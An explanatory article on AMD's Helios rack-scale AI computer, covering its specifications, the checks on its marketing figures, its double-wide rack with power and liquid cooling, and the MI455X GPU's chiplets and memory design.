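# AMD's Helios rack-scale AI system: design and specifications

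## What AMD showed in January 2026 and how to read its numbers

Helios is an AI computer that fills a whole data-centre rack. AMD, an American supplier of PC and server processors, designed it to hold 72 of its Instinct MI455X chips and 18 server processors. It is AMD's first *rack-scale system*, meaning a rack designed and run as one computer rather than as separate servers. Customers buy such machines to train large AI models and to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, presented Helios on 5 January 2026 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, and AMD launched it on 23 July (AMD, 2026).

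The MI455X is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip named for the years when it was mainly used to draw images for video games. GPUs are good at doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is most of the work in an AI model. A conventional processor, the CPU, runs the operating system and assigns tasks to the GPU. Each MI455X is a large package containing a dozen pieces of silicon for computing and moving data, with memory chips around them.

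### Why a rack works as one computer

A large language model is made up of numbers called parameters, and a GPU can calculate at full speed only with numbers in its own memory. AMD aims Helios at models with a trillion or more parameters. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which is more than the 432 gigabytes of memory on one MI455X. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. Training takes even more memory, because the software keeps several additional numbers for every parameter while it adjusts them.

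So engineers split the model across many GPUs, but this creates a second problem because the GPUs have to wait for each other's results. One common method divides each large matrix in the model among several GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own share, the GPUs add their partial results, and only then can the next layer of the model start. A big model has dozens of layers, and it runs all of them for every word or piece of a word it writes. Slow links between the GPUs lengthen each wait, and a waiting GPU does nothing useful.

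Before Helios, AMD had solved this for eight GPUs at a time. It offers the MI355X, the previous generation's main AI chip, as a platform of eight GPUs on one baseboard, which fits in a single server. Cloud companies and server makers filled racks with these platforms, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD says Instinct MI400X GPU is 10X faster than MI300X* (2025) pointed out that such racks had to connect the groups of eight by Ethernet, while Nvidia was already using a faster kind of link across a full rack. Eight MI355X GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which a trillion parameters at 16 bits would nearly fill. The 72 GPUs in a Helios rack have 31 terabytes. AMD's technical introduction to Helios describes the change as moving the boundary of the machine from the server to the rack.

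That boundary separates two networks. The *scale-up network* lets every GPU in the rack read and write every other GPU's memory. Helios uses UALink over Ethernet for this, a version of an open standard for memory access between accelerators. The *scale-out network* connects racks to each other, so customers can build clusters of thousands of racks. It reaches much further but carries much less data per GPU, so software that splits a model across several racks has to keep the parts that exchange the most data in the same rack.

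### The rack on the stage

Su had a complete rack brought to the keynote. In Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), she says it weighs nearly 7,000 pounds, more than two compact cars. The rack is twice the normal width and follows the Open Rack Wide standard, which Meta submitted to the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs. AMD also took out one *compute tray*, the removable unit that holds the processors, to show the audience. Each rack has 18 trays, and each tray contains four GPUs, one CPU code-named Venice, and network chips from AMD's Pensando division, all liquid-cooled.

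ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) records Su holding up an MI455X and then a Venice after the tray, the first public appearance of either chip. She gave expected figures but no measured results for Helios.

AMD's press release from that day contains very few of those figures. AMD (2026) promised "up to 3 AI exaflops" per rack and named the GPU, CPU and network card, but included no specification table. The fuller list comes from Su's speech and two specialist reports on the show, ServeTheHome's *AMD’s EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*.

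| Helios, one rack | Figure in January 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 Instinct MI455X | Rev |
| CPUs | 18 EPYC "Venice", with 4,608 cores in total | ServeTheHome |
| GPU memory | 31 TB of HBM4 | Rev |
| Memory bandwidth, all GPUs together | 1.4 PB/s | Tom's Hardware |
| Peak rate, 4-bit numbers | 2.9 exaflops | Rev |
| Peak rate, 8-bit numbers | 1.4 exaflops | Tom's Hardware |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 260 TB/s | Rev |
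| Scale-out bandwidth | 43 TB/s | Rev |
| Weight | nearly 7,000 pounds (just under 3.2 tonnes) | Rev |
| Release | later in 2026 | Rev |

Su forecast that the world would need more than 10 yottaflops of computing within five years, up from about 100 zettaflops in 2025. A yottaflop is 10^24 operations per second, so 10 yottaflops would take about 3.4 million Helios racks running at full rated speed.

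### Reading the figures

Giga means 10^9, tera 10^12, peta 10^15 and exa 10^18. Almost every figure in the table is the figure for one GPU multiplied by 72, so it is easy to check. CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs* (2025) gives AMD's per-GPU figures for memory, arithmetic and scale-out, and AMD's technical introduction gives the per-GPU figure for scale-up.

| Quantity | One GPU | Times 72 | Rack figure |
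|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 432 GB | 31,104 GB | 31 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.6 TB/s | 1,411 TB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Peak rate, 4-bit | 40 petaflops | 2,880 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Peak rate, 8-bit | 20 petaflops | 1,440 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
| Scale-up, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Scale-out, both directions | 0.6 TB/s | 43.2 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

The sums come out. They also explain why the press release has 3 exaflops where Su said 2.9: both are roundings of 2.88.

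**Memory.** HBM4 is the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Capacity limits how large a model the GPU can hold. Bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read or write each second, often limits how fast the model answers. If a model's parameters filled all 432 gigabytes and the GPU had to read all of them to produce each piece of text, each reading would take 22 milliseconds at 19.6 terabytes per second. The GPU could do about 45 readings a second, no matter how fast its arithmetic. Serving many users from each reading raises total output but doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

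AMD uses "exaflop" here to mean 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. An exaflop figure means little without the precision of the numbers, since the same GPU does twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Four bits have only sixteen possible patterns, so they represent numbers very coarsely. AMD's Helios brochure specifies MXFP4 and MXFP8, two Open Compute Project formats that partly compensate for this by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor. Each number's bits record its size relative to the rest of the block, and the scale factor sets the size of the block as a whole. Where a source gives exaflops for Helios without naming a format, the figure is the 4-bit rate.

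Both exaflop figures are peak rates, which the rack would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. Real work never reaches them because the processor waits for data and may have to lower its clock speed under heavy load. In *Posts by Ben Sander*, Sander, an AMD engineer, distinguishes the peak from two measurable rates. *Max-achievable FLOPs* is the highest rate that a GPU sustains in tests of matrix multiplications of many sizes. *Typical attained FLOPs*, which he introduced in October 2026, is the average over a representative set of multiplications that testers choose beforehand, so they can't pick the sizes that give the best results afterwards. AMD's January figures include neither rate for Helios.

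Network engineers count in bits and memory engineers in bytes, which are eight bits each, so Tb/s means terabits per second and TB/s means terabytes per second. Makers of network equipment also often quote *bidirectional* bandwidth, which doubles the number by adding the data going out to the data coming in. According to the brochure, each Helios GPU gets up to 2.4 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth, equivalent to three of AMD's 800-gigabit network cards. That is 300 gigabytes per second, the number in CRN's report. The total for 72 GPUs is 21.6 TB/s, about half of the 43 TB/s Su announced, so the announced figure must count both directions, although the brochure prints it without a label. AMD's technical introduction explicitly marks the 3.6 TB/s figure for the scale-up network as bidirectional.

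The three kinds of bandwidth are easier to compare in one direction only. A GPU can read its own memory at 19.6 terabytes per second, receive data from the rest of its rack at 1.8, and receive data from other racks at 0.3. Moving 432 gigabytes, one GPU's worth of memory, takes about 0.02 seconds at the first rate, 0.24 at the second and 1.44 at the third. These rates are also peaks, and the times leave out the delay before the first byte arrives. Still, a GPU can receive data six times faster from inside its rack than from outside, which is a good reason to have 72 GPUs in the rack instead of eight.

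### Seven months of the same numbers

AMD had disclosed all of these specifications before CES. On 12 June AMD (2025) previewed Helios at its Advancing AI event in San Jose, California, with a release that gave little detail beyond the families of chips it would use. Su gave the specifications in her keynote that day, which CRN reported as 72 GPUs, 31 terabytes of memory, 1.4 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 2.9 and 1.4 exaflops, and 260 and 43 terabytes per second for the two networks. These figures are identical to the January ones. Tom's Hardware initially reported that the rack had 128 GPUs, then corrected the number to 72.

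AMD (2025) first showed the Helios rack publicly on 14 October, as a static display at the Open Compute Project's summit in San Jose, where Meta introduced the Open Rack Wide standard. ServeTheHome's January article treats CES as the public debut, which is true of the two chips but not of the rack. In October, AMD was releasing Helios as a reference design for other manufacturers to build from and adapt, and expected volume deployment in 2026. It was still calling the GPU by its family name, MI450 Series. In November, at a meeting for financial analysts, AMD (2025) identified the Helios chip as the MI455X.

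A blog post that accompanied the October display repeated the June figures and added that Helios delivers up to 36 times the performance of previous generations (AMD, 2025). According to the footnote, this compares a rack of 72 new GPUs with a platform of eight MI355X GPUs, both at their 4-bit peak. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so the gain per GPU is fourfold, which is still a large step for one generation.

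Su's claim at CES that the MI455X delivers up to ten times more performance than its predecessor needs similar care. Peak arithmetic improves only fourfold, so the claim must rest on something else. The June release gives the same tenfold figure, with a footnote describing it as a projection for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. AMD's engineers based the projection on the design of a future GPU. The gain may well be real for such models, since they depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, where Helios improves most. In January 2026, however, the figure was an estimate that had been circulating since before the rack's first public display.

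The specifications were also projections. In a footnote to the 2.9 exaflops figure on its page for the show, AMD (2026) describes the Instinct specifications as engineering projections as of 10 November 2025 that may change. Figures that stayed exactly the same from June to January look like design targets, which a company can reasonably announce for a machine it has yet to ship. AMD later revised one of them, the memory bandwidth, which it now gives as up to 1.67 petabytes per second for the rack.

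## The double-wide rack: layout, power and liquid cooling

A single MI455X can draw up to 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle, according to an AMD brochure (2026). Helios runs 72 of these chips in one cabinet, on trays less than five centimetres high, and nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. Most of the rack's unusual features, including its width, result from the need to supply that much current and remove that much heat.

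### Open Rack Wide

The Open Compute Project's existing standard, Open Rack, is 600 millimetres wide. Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* introduced a double-wide version in October 2025, before the project had approved it. The project's press release of 29 April 2026, *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI*, lists the double-wide specification among newly approved contributions, almost four months after Lisa Su showed the rack at CES.

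AMD's technical introduction describes Open Rack Wide as developed in partnership with Meta and first adopted by Helios. AMD had previewed Helios four months before Meta published anything, so the rack and its standard were probably developed together, which makes the standard a little less neutral than the word "open" suggests. The public specification is still useful because AMD doesn't sell the rack. Companies such as HPE and Supermicro build their own versions from the reference design, and the specification lets makers of frames, power shelves and cooling parts work to the same dimensions.

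The Helios rack is 120 centimetres wide and 44 OU tall, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. A launch report on the Russian news site ServerNews, *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026), also gives the height as 44 OU. An OU, or OpenU, is the unit of height for equipment in an Open Rack. Open Compute Project's *Open Rack V2 Specification* sets it at 48 millimetres, slightly more than the 44.45 millimetres of a conventional rack unit. Forty-four OU therefore come to 2.11 metres of usable height, and the frame adds more.

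For comparison, Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Rack Meets Requirements of OCP’s Open Rack Version 3* describes an ordinary Open Rack, made by nVent, that also has 44 units and stands 2.29 metres tall.

| | nVent's single-wide Open Rack | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 600 mm | 1,200 mm |
| Equipment height | 44 units | 44 OU |
| Weight | up to 1,400 kg of equipment | just under 3,200 kg in total |
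| Power | up to 120 kW | up to 246 kW |

By these measures, Helios is roughly two full Open Racks joined together. Two separate racks would have been easier to move but would have split the GPUs between two cabinets. Helios connects its GPUs entirely with copper cables, which can carry such fast signals only over short distances, and a wide rack keeps all 72 GPUs close to the same switches. It also lets four very large chip packages lie flat in one tray, with space left for a CPU, network cards and coolant pipes. On its product page, AMD lists wider trays, higher power and liquid cooling as reasons for the format.

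In its October 2025 post on the standard, AMD says the double-wide layout "reduces weight density", and a rough calculation supports this. If Helios is as deep as an older Open Rack, about 1.07 metres, it covers 1.28 square metres and weighs about 2,500 kilograms per square metre. The same equipment in a rack of normal width would weigh nearly 5,000 kilograms per square metre. Helios is still slightly heavier for its area than a full conventional Open Rack, since nVent's rack, loaded to its limit, holds about 2,200 kilograms per square metre, not counting the frame. If Helios arrives assembled, the building's floor, doors and lifts need to handle a single load that is 1.2 metres wide and weighs more than three tonnes.

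### From top to bottom

TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree* reports what Patrick Kennedy of ServeTheHome found when he examined the rack that AMD displayed in October 2025. A management switch and power shelves, which supply the rack's electricity, were at the top. The switch trays were in the middle, with compute trays above and below them, and more power shelves were at the bottom.

Putting the switches in the middle of the rack brings them closer to the farthest compute tray than putting them at one end would, which shortens the longest copper cables. Power shelves at both ends also shorten the path of the current.

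According to AMD's solution brief, each of the 18 compute trays is 1 OU high. Together they take up 18 of the rack's 44 units. The other 26 are for the six switch trays, the power shelves and the management equipment. ServeTheHome describes the rack as fully populated.

The parts that connect the trays are at the back of the rack. A vertical *busbar*, a thick metal conductor, supplies electricity to every tray. A manifold, a large pipe with many outlets, supplies coolant and takes it back. Beside them, four cable cartridges hold the wiring of the scale-up network. Each tray slides in from the front and plugs into the connections it requires in one movement. Engineers call these connections *blind-mate* because nobody has to see or reach the connectors to join them.

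Buyers can rearrange much of this layout. Meta's own version stood opposite AMD's rack at the October summit, in a frame made by Rittal. Kennedy saw four 64-port Ethernet switches at the top, where AMD had put power shelves. Meta had moved the power equipment into a sidecar, a separate cabinet alongside, which supplied the rack through a horizontal busbar connected at the top and in the middle. This frees space in the main rack, but the sidecar takes up extra floor space.

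Before Helios appeared, Meta (2024) presented Mount Diablo, a separate power rack it was developing with Microsoft that supplies 400 volts of direct current. The stated purpose was to fit more AI accelerators into each computing rack. Moving power equipment to its own rack is a reasonable trade when the most valuable space in the building is within reach of a copper cable.

### From the building to the chip

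Data centres mostly distribute electricity as alternating current, but chips need direct current at a very low voltage. In AMD's reference rack, the power shelves convert the alternating current to direct current and feed it to the busbar, which runs at 50 volts according to ServeTheHome. Each tray draws current from the busbar and lowers the voltage further for its processors.

Power is voltage multiplied by current, so supplying the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A rack that draws 246 kilowatts at 50 volts needs 4,920 amperes, several hundred times what a household socket supplies. The heat a conductor produces rises with the square of the current, which helps explain why the busbar itself has liquid cooling, an unusual feature that ServeTheHome describes. At Mount Diablo's 400 volts, the current would be 615 amperes, an eighth as much, and the same conductor would produce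 one sixty-fourth as much heat.

The final voltage conversion is harder still because processors run at roughly one volt, so a GPU that uses 2,500 watts draws around 2,500 amperes. At that current, even a few centimetres of metal would waste a noticeable amount of power, so designers put the last converters as close to the chip as they can.

#### How much the rack draws

The 72 GPUs use most of the rack's power. At 2,500 watts each, they need 180 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs, switches, network cards and conversion losses. AMD's solution brief doesn't list a total for the rack. Neither do the Helios pages from HPE (*AI Rack-scale*) and Supermicro, which both build it.

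Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit* (2026), which appeared at the July launch, presents a data-centre design for Helios that allows for a total of up to 246 kilowatts per rack. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, developed the design with AMD. ServeTheHome reports 245 kilowatts of heat per rack, a figure it attributes to AMD. The two figures should be close, because a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat.

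Subtracting the GPUs leaves 66 kilowatts, or 27 percent of the total, for 18 CPUs and their memory, up to 216 network cards, 12 switch chips, local storage, management equipment and losses in the power shelves. If the shelves lost 3 percent of their input, that would account for about 7 kilowatts. The remainder is plausible for so much equipment, but both 2,500 watts per GPU and 246 kilowatts for the rack are upper limits. Operators can use these design values to decide how much power supply and cooling to install, but the electricity bill will depend on how heavily they use the rack.

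Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) puts the Helios rack's 246 kilowatts at roughly 20 times the density of a conventional company rack. Helios is twice as wide as a standard rack, which explains part of the difference and matters more in comparisons with other AI racks. The same article mentions the equipment maker Vertiv's 132-kilowatt designs for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an earlier, standard-width rack of 72 GPUs. Helios draws 123 kilowatts per standard rack width, slightly less than the Nvidia rack, but it draws far more per GPU.

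#### When part of the supply fails

AMD's technical introduction lists a choice of redundancy schemes for the power shelves:

- **N+1** adds one spare. If six shelves can carry the full load, the rack has seven, and any one can fail.
- **N+N** provides two complete sets, each able to run the whole rack. With separate feeds from the building, the rack can lose an entire feed and keep going.
- **4 to make 3** divides the supply into four parts, any three of which can carry the load.

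The schemes differ in how much spare capacity they need. For a load of 246 kilowatts, N+N needs 492 kilowatts of supply capacity. Splitting the supply into four parts of 82 kilowatts takes 328 kilowatts, a third less, and still covers the loss of any one part. In normal operation, each part then carries 61.5 kilowatts, three quarters of its rating. N+1 can be the cheapest, but a spare shelf doesn't help if all the shelves share one feed and it fails. AMD leaves the choice to the operator because the right scheme depends on how the building distributes its power.

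If the building's power fails completely, banks of capacitors keep the rack running long enough to shut down in an orderly way. Capacitors hold much less energy than batteries of the same size but can release it very quickly. At full load, the rack uses 246 kilojoules every second, about as much energy as a good laptop battery holds, so the capacitors can power it only briefly. Longer outages require batteries or generators elsewhere in the building.

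### Where the heat goes

Helios uses direct liquid cooling because air can't practically cool a tray like this. Four GPUs at full power give off 10 kilowatts, and the tray is only 48 millimetres high, which leaves little room for fans or metal fins. Coolant flows through *cold plates*, hollow metal plates that sit against the chips, and picks up their heat within millimetres of the silicon.

The warm liquid flows from the cold plates through couplings at the back of the tray and into the manifold. ServeTheHome gives the flow as 385 litres a minute for the rack, or 6.4 litres a second. A litre of water needs about 4.2 kilojoules to warm by one degree Celsius, so the coolant carries off 27 kilowatts for every degree it warms. According to AMD, the liquid captures roughly 89 percent of the rack's heat, which is about 218 kilowatts, so the coolant must leave the rack about 8 degrees warmer than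 it entered.

Motivair (2026), the cooling company that Schneider Electric bought in 2025, gives the coolant's supply temperature in the joint design as 40 °C. The coolant would return at about 48 °C, still well below the temperature at which a working processor has to slow down.

The rack's coolant circulates inside the building between the racks and a *coolant distribution unit*, a large cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. There it passes its heat to a second loop of water, which arrives at 36 °C and carries the heat outdoors. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels in the cold plates from contaminants in the building's water.

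The high coolant temperatures save money by letting simple outdoor coolers remove the heat. These blow outside air past the pipes, which works when the air is cooler than the liquid inside. In most climates, outdoor air stays below 36 °C nearly all year, and some evaporating water can help on hot days. Refrigeration machines, called chillers, cost more to buy and use much more electricity. Motivair claims the warmer design saves on both equipment and electricity.

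The plan's cooling capacity is at least internally consistent. A new building has two groups of 20 Helios racks, each with three coolant distribution units, including one spare. The smaller version for existing buildings has ten racks and two units, including one spare. According to Motivair, liquid removes 84 percent of the heat, so each working unit must handle about 2.07 megawatts in both versions.

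#### The heat that stays in the air

AMD's liquid-cooling share of 89 percent implies that each rack releases about 27 kilowatts of heat into the room's air, and Motivair's 84 percent implies about 39. Either is more than an entire conventional rack gives off. Across a hall of 40 Helios racks, the difference is almost half a megawatt. Sizing the air conditioning for Motivair's figure is safer, because an operator who relied on AMD's would be seriously short of cooling if Motivair's were right.

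ServeTheHome describes both the compute trays and the switch trays as "entirely liquid cooled", which is hard to reconcile with either figure for heat released into the air. If none of that heat came from the trays, the power shelves and management equipment would have to produce all 27 to 39 kilowatts. The shelves would be wasting more than a tenth of the rack's power, when good modern ones waste a few percent. Some of the heat almost certainly comes from the trays, either from small components without a cold plate or from warm metal and pipes. "Fully liquid-cooled" makes sense if it means that the main chips all have liquid cooling, but at least a tenth of the heat still goes into the air. AMD's own brief uses the more modest term "Liquid Cooled".

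The joint design offers two ways to cool the warm air from the racks. The first encloses the aisle behind the racks and ducts the hot air to *fan walls*, large banks of fans with cooling coils, along the edge of the room. A new hall needs seven fan walls with this method. The second mounts a radiator, called a rear-door heat exchanger, on the back of each rack. It transfers most of the remaining heat to water as the air leaves the rack, so the hall needs only two fan walls.

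Motivair puts the resulting power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.121 to 1.137. PUE is the electricity the whole building uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. At 1.121, the building uses 30 kilowatts for cooling and other overheads for every fully loaded Helios rack. Fierce Network gives an industry average closer to 1.5, which would mean 123 kilowatts. The comparison somewhat favors the new design, because its figures come from a model of a building at full load, while the average includes many old and half-empty buildings. Even so, a system that puts most of its heat into 48-degree water should be much more efficient than one that chills air.

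Losing coolant flow would be more urgent than losing air conditioning, because a chip that gives off 2,500 watts heats up very fast. The plan therefore puts the coolant pumps on backup power and stores enough cool water for five minutes at maximum load, which gives the outdoor equipment time to restart after a power cut.

### Fitting Helios into a building

A *greenfield* site, built from scratch, can be designed for the rack from the start. The joint design fits 40 Helios racks and 22 air-cooled support racks within 10.44 megawatts. The Helios racks would take 9.84 megawatts, leaving 600 kilowatts for the support racks. Motivair lists the support racks at up to 45 kilowatts each, but they can average only 27 kilowatts if every Helios rack runs at its limit.

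In the retrofit plan for an existing building, the owner replaces three groups of 44 racks with up to ten Helios racks and seven support racks. Another 176 racks of 20 kilowatts each stay in place.

If the 132 racks being removed also used 20 kilowatts each, they used 2.64 megawatts together. The total capacity afterwards is 6.15 megawatts, which leaves 2.63 megawatts for the new racks after subtracting the racks that stay. The building's power supply therefore hardly changes, and 17 racks use about as much as 132 did before. Even counting each Helios rack as two, the new equipment occupies about 27 standard widths, so floor space is unlikely to be scarce. Electricity and plumbing for liquid cooling are scarcer, and an air-cooled hall may have no such plumbing at all.

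Rob Bunger, who directs data-centre design at Schneider Electric, told Fierce Network that such a plan could shorten a typical project by months. His company sells the equipment in the drawings, which gives him an interest in the claim, but it is plausible for the customers he has in mind, many of whom have never built for racks like this. The package includes floor layouts, piping drawings, electrical diagrams, and computer models of the power system and airflow for both the new building and the retrofit.

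### Watching the rack and replacing a tray

Parts will regularly fail in a machine with 24 trays and thousands of fast connections. AMD designed Helios so that a repair affects as little of the rack as possible, which starts with identifying the failed part.

Software called AMD Rack Infrastructure Manager collects readings on power, temperature and hardware health from all 24 trays. It reports them through Redfish, an industry standard for managing servers over a network, so operators can read them with tools they may already use for other machines. ServeTheHome reports that the monitoring also covers the power shelves, the liquid-cooling system and temperature sensors throughout the rack.

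Leaks are a particular concern because the coolant runs close to a conductor that carries thousands of amperes. AMD builds leak detection into the rack and describes it as location-aware, which should save a technician from searching 24 trays. HPE offers its own Rack Management Controller for its liquid-cooled racks, with leak detection, live monitoring and automatic control, so an operator's screens and alarms may depend on who built the rack.

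A repair to a compute tray, as AMD describes the design, goes roughly like this:

1. The monitoring data identify the tray and the faulty module in it, so the technician arrives with the right part.
2. The technician pulls the tray forward. At the back it separates from the busbar, the coolant couplings and the cable cartridges. The couplings close as they part, so nobody has to drain the rack.
3. The other 23 trays keep their power and coolant and go on running.
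4. The replacement slides in, and the same connections join again as it reaches the back.

A compute tray weighs 170 pounds (77 kilograms), and ServeTheHome reports that inserting one takes 265 pounds of force, equal to the weight of 120 kilograms. A switch tray takes 690 pounds of force, equal to the weight of more than 300 kilograms, because it has to connect to the busbar, the coolant supply and a very large number of signal contacts at the same time. Installers therefore need levers or a tool, as well as a lift to hold the tray level.

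AMD also promises on its product page that the built-in connections "eliminate recabling". That is true for the scale-up network, whose wiring stays in the cartridges when a technician removes a tray. The scale-out network's cables to other racks don't run through the cartridges, so the technician presumably has to move them from the old tray to the new one.

Removing a switch tray leaves all the compute trays in place, and the GPUs keep communicating through the other five switch trays at reduced speed. Removing a compute tray takes four GPUs away from whatever program was using them. AMD lets operators divide the rack into isolated groups of trays, so a GPU fault stops only the work in its own group, which restarts from its last saved state. A customer who trains one model on all 72 GPUs has only one group, so the whole training run stops and restarts from its last save, even though the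 other 23 trays stay on during the repair, as AMD promises.

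## The MI455X GPU and its HBM4 memory

Each MI455X package contains 12 silicon chips and 12 stacks of memory. AMD says it has 320 billion transistors. AMD's specification sheet for the MI355X lists 185 billion. Both GPUs have 256 basic computing units, so the extra transistors went into making each unit do more and supplying it with data. Supplying the data is harder, because the arithmetic circuits can process numbers far faster than any memory can deliver them.

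### Twelve chips in one package

A lithography machine prints circuits onto silicon through a frame of about 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. The MI455X contains four times that area of processor silicon. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis by Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at 3,470 square millimetres. AMD therefore divides the processor into smaller chips, known as chiplets or dies.

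| Part | Number | Process | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator complex die (XCD) | 8 | 2 nm | arithmetic |
| Fabric and cache die (FCD) | 2 | 3 nm | cache, memory controllers, links between the compute dies |
| Input-output die (IOD) | 2 | 3 nm | links to the CPU, the network cards and the other GPUs |
| HBM4 stack | 12 | | 36 GB of memory each |

Dividing the processor also lets AMD choose a manufacturing process for each part. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes the compute dies with N2, its first process with transistors whose gate surrounds the current's path. These transistors leak less current and take up less room. Cache and input-output circuits gain little from the densest processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, so AMD uses N3P, from the older 3-nanometre generation, for the dies that contain them.

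TSMC stacks four compute dies on each fabric and cache die by *hybrid bonding*, which connects the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder. There can be a very large number of tiny contacts, and the cache lies directly under the circuits that use it. TSMC then places the two stacked assemblies alongside the input-output dies and the memory, using a packaging method called CoWoS-L. Small pieces of silicon called bridges, located under the edges of neighbouring chips, carry the wiring between them.

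The finished module covers 5.5 times the area of a lithography frame, which Shan and colleagues call the largest of its kind now shipping. They also write that AMD made room for 12 memory stacks by lengthening the base dies. The memory-facing side of each base die was 29 millimetres long in the earlier MI300X, too short for three stacks in a row. It is 32 millimetres long in the new module, so three stacks fit along each of two sides of both dies.

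Shan and colleagues believe that the bridges contain working circuits as well as wires, which would be a first for a product. At ISSCC 2026, a chip-design conference, TSMC presented a bridge with repeaters that refresh a signal halfway across, so the chips at either end need less circuitry to drive it. TSMC's test package had two base dies, two input-output dies and 12 HBM4 stacks, like the MI455X. This similarity makes Shan and colleagues' conclusion likely, but it is still an inference from TSMC's slides.

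The basic computing unit is the *work group processor* (WGP). Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) lists 34 on each compute die, two of which AMD disables. A die with defects in one or two WGPs is therefore still usable. The eight dies have 32 enabled WGPs each, for a total of 256.

### Following one matrix multiplication

Most of an AI model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. To calculate each entry in the product of matrices A and B, the GPU takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies their numbers in pairs and adds the results. It does this for every combination of row and column, so it uses each number in A once for every column of B.

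At its peak 4-bit rate, the MI455X performs about 1,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. A byte holds two 4-bit parameters, and each use of a parameter takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. To keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle, the GPU must therefore use each parameter about 430 times per read, for instance by processing 430 pieces of text at once.

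Software cuts the result into tiles and gives each WGP one tile at a time. A tile of 256 by 256 entries, for example, requires 256 rows of A and 256 columns of B, which the WGP processes in slices.

#### The L2 cache

A slice first travels from HBM to the L2 cache, a fast memory on the fabric and cache dies that keeps recently used data. The L2 holds 192 megabytes and can supply 54 terabytes per second, more than twice the rate of HBM. A second WGP that needs the same slice can get it from the cache.

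The L2 consists of two 96-megabyte caches, one on each fabric and cache die. A WGP can reach only the cache on its own die, although either cache can hold data from any part of the GPU's memory. If WGPs on both sides need the same matrix, both caches store a copy, and the useful capacity falls towards 96 megabytes. In the previous generation, a computing unit could also use the cache on the other die. According to Chips and Cheese, AMD gave this up to improve *atomic operations*, in which a processor reads and changes a value without interference from another processor. With the new arrangement, the GPU also no longer has to flush its caches for all compute dies to read the same data.

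AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the chip's architecture, compares the MI455X's 192 megabytes of L2 cache with 32 on the MI355X. The MI355X also had a 256-megabyte Infinity Cache behind its L2, which AMD has removed, so the total shared cache has fallen from 288 megabytes to 192. In return, the new L2 has three times the total bandwidth of the old Infinity Cache, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*. Programmers also have one fewer layer to manage.

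#### What multicast multiplies

Even at 54 terabytes per second, an equal share for each of the 256 WGPs is only 88 bytes per clock cycle. A WGP working at full speed on the 256-by-256 tile uses 128 bytes per cycle, 64 from A and 64 from B, not counting the scale factors that accompany 4-bit numbers. At that rate of supply, it would be idle for almost a third of the time.

AMD's remedy is the *multicast load*. WGPs whose tiles lie in the same rows of the result need the same slice of A. One multicast instruction reads that slice from the L2 once, and a circuit called the Broadcast Arbitrator copies it to every WGP that needs it. If four WGPs share the slice, each accounts for 16 bytes of L2 traffic per cycle for A and 64 bytes for its own slice of B. The total is 80 bytes, just within its share of 88. Sixteen WGPs in a four-by-four arrangement can share slices of both matrices, which reduces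 the total to 32 bytes per WGP.

AMD describes this as bandwidth amplification of up to four times. Chips and Cheese explains that the amplification happens after the L2, when one byte leaves the cache and four copies arrive in four local memories. The L2 still supplies at most 54 terabytes per second, and HBM at most 23.3. AMD's term "effective memory bandwidth" is fair for large multiplications, where the GPU would otherwise fetch the same data repeatedly.

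It is misleading for a model that writes text for a single user, because matrix B then shrinks to one column and the GPU needs each parameter only once. The WGPs have almost no data to share, so HBM speed determines how fast the answer appears.

#### Local memory and the matrix units

Each WGP has 320 kilobytes of local memory, which programmers control directly, and a 64-kilobyte data cache. ServeTheHome reports 256 and 64 kilobytes, but only AMD's figures match the total of 96 megabytes that AMD publishes, which is 384 kilobytes for each of the 256 WGPs.

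A unit called the Tensor Data Mover fills the local memory. The program specifies the shape and position of the slice it needs, and the mover fetches it while the WGP calculates with an earlier one. On the MI355X, data had to pass through the registers, the small memories beside the arithmetic units, and took up space there. Matching slices of A and B, each 256 numbers deep, together take up 64 kilobytes, so the local memory can hold five pairs and the mover can fetch slices well before the WGP needs them.

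The WGP's four matrix units then multiply the slices in small blocks, mostly 16 rows by 16 columns. The registers keep the running sums. In this example, the tile's 65,536 four-byte sums fill 256 kilobytes, half of the WGP's vector registers. After the last slice, the WGP writes the finished tile back to memory.

### Where 40.26 petaflops comes from

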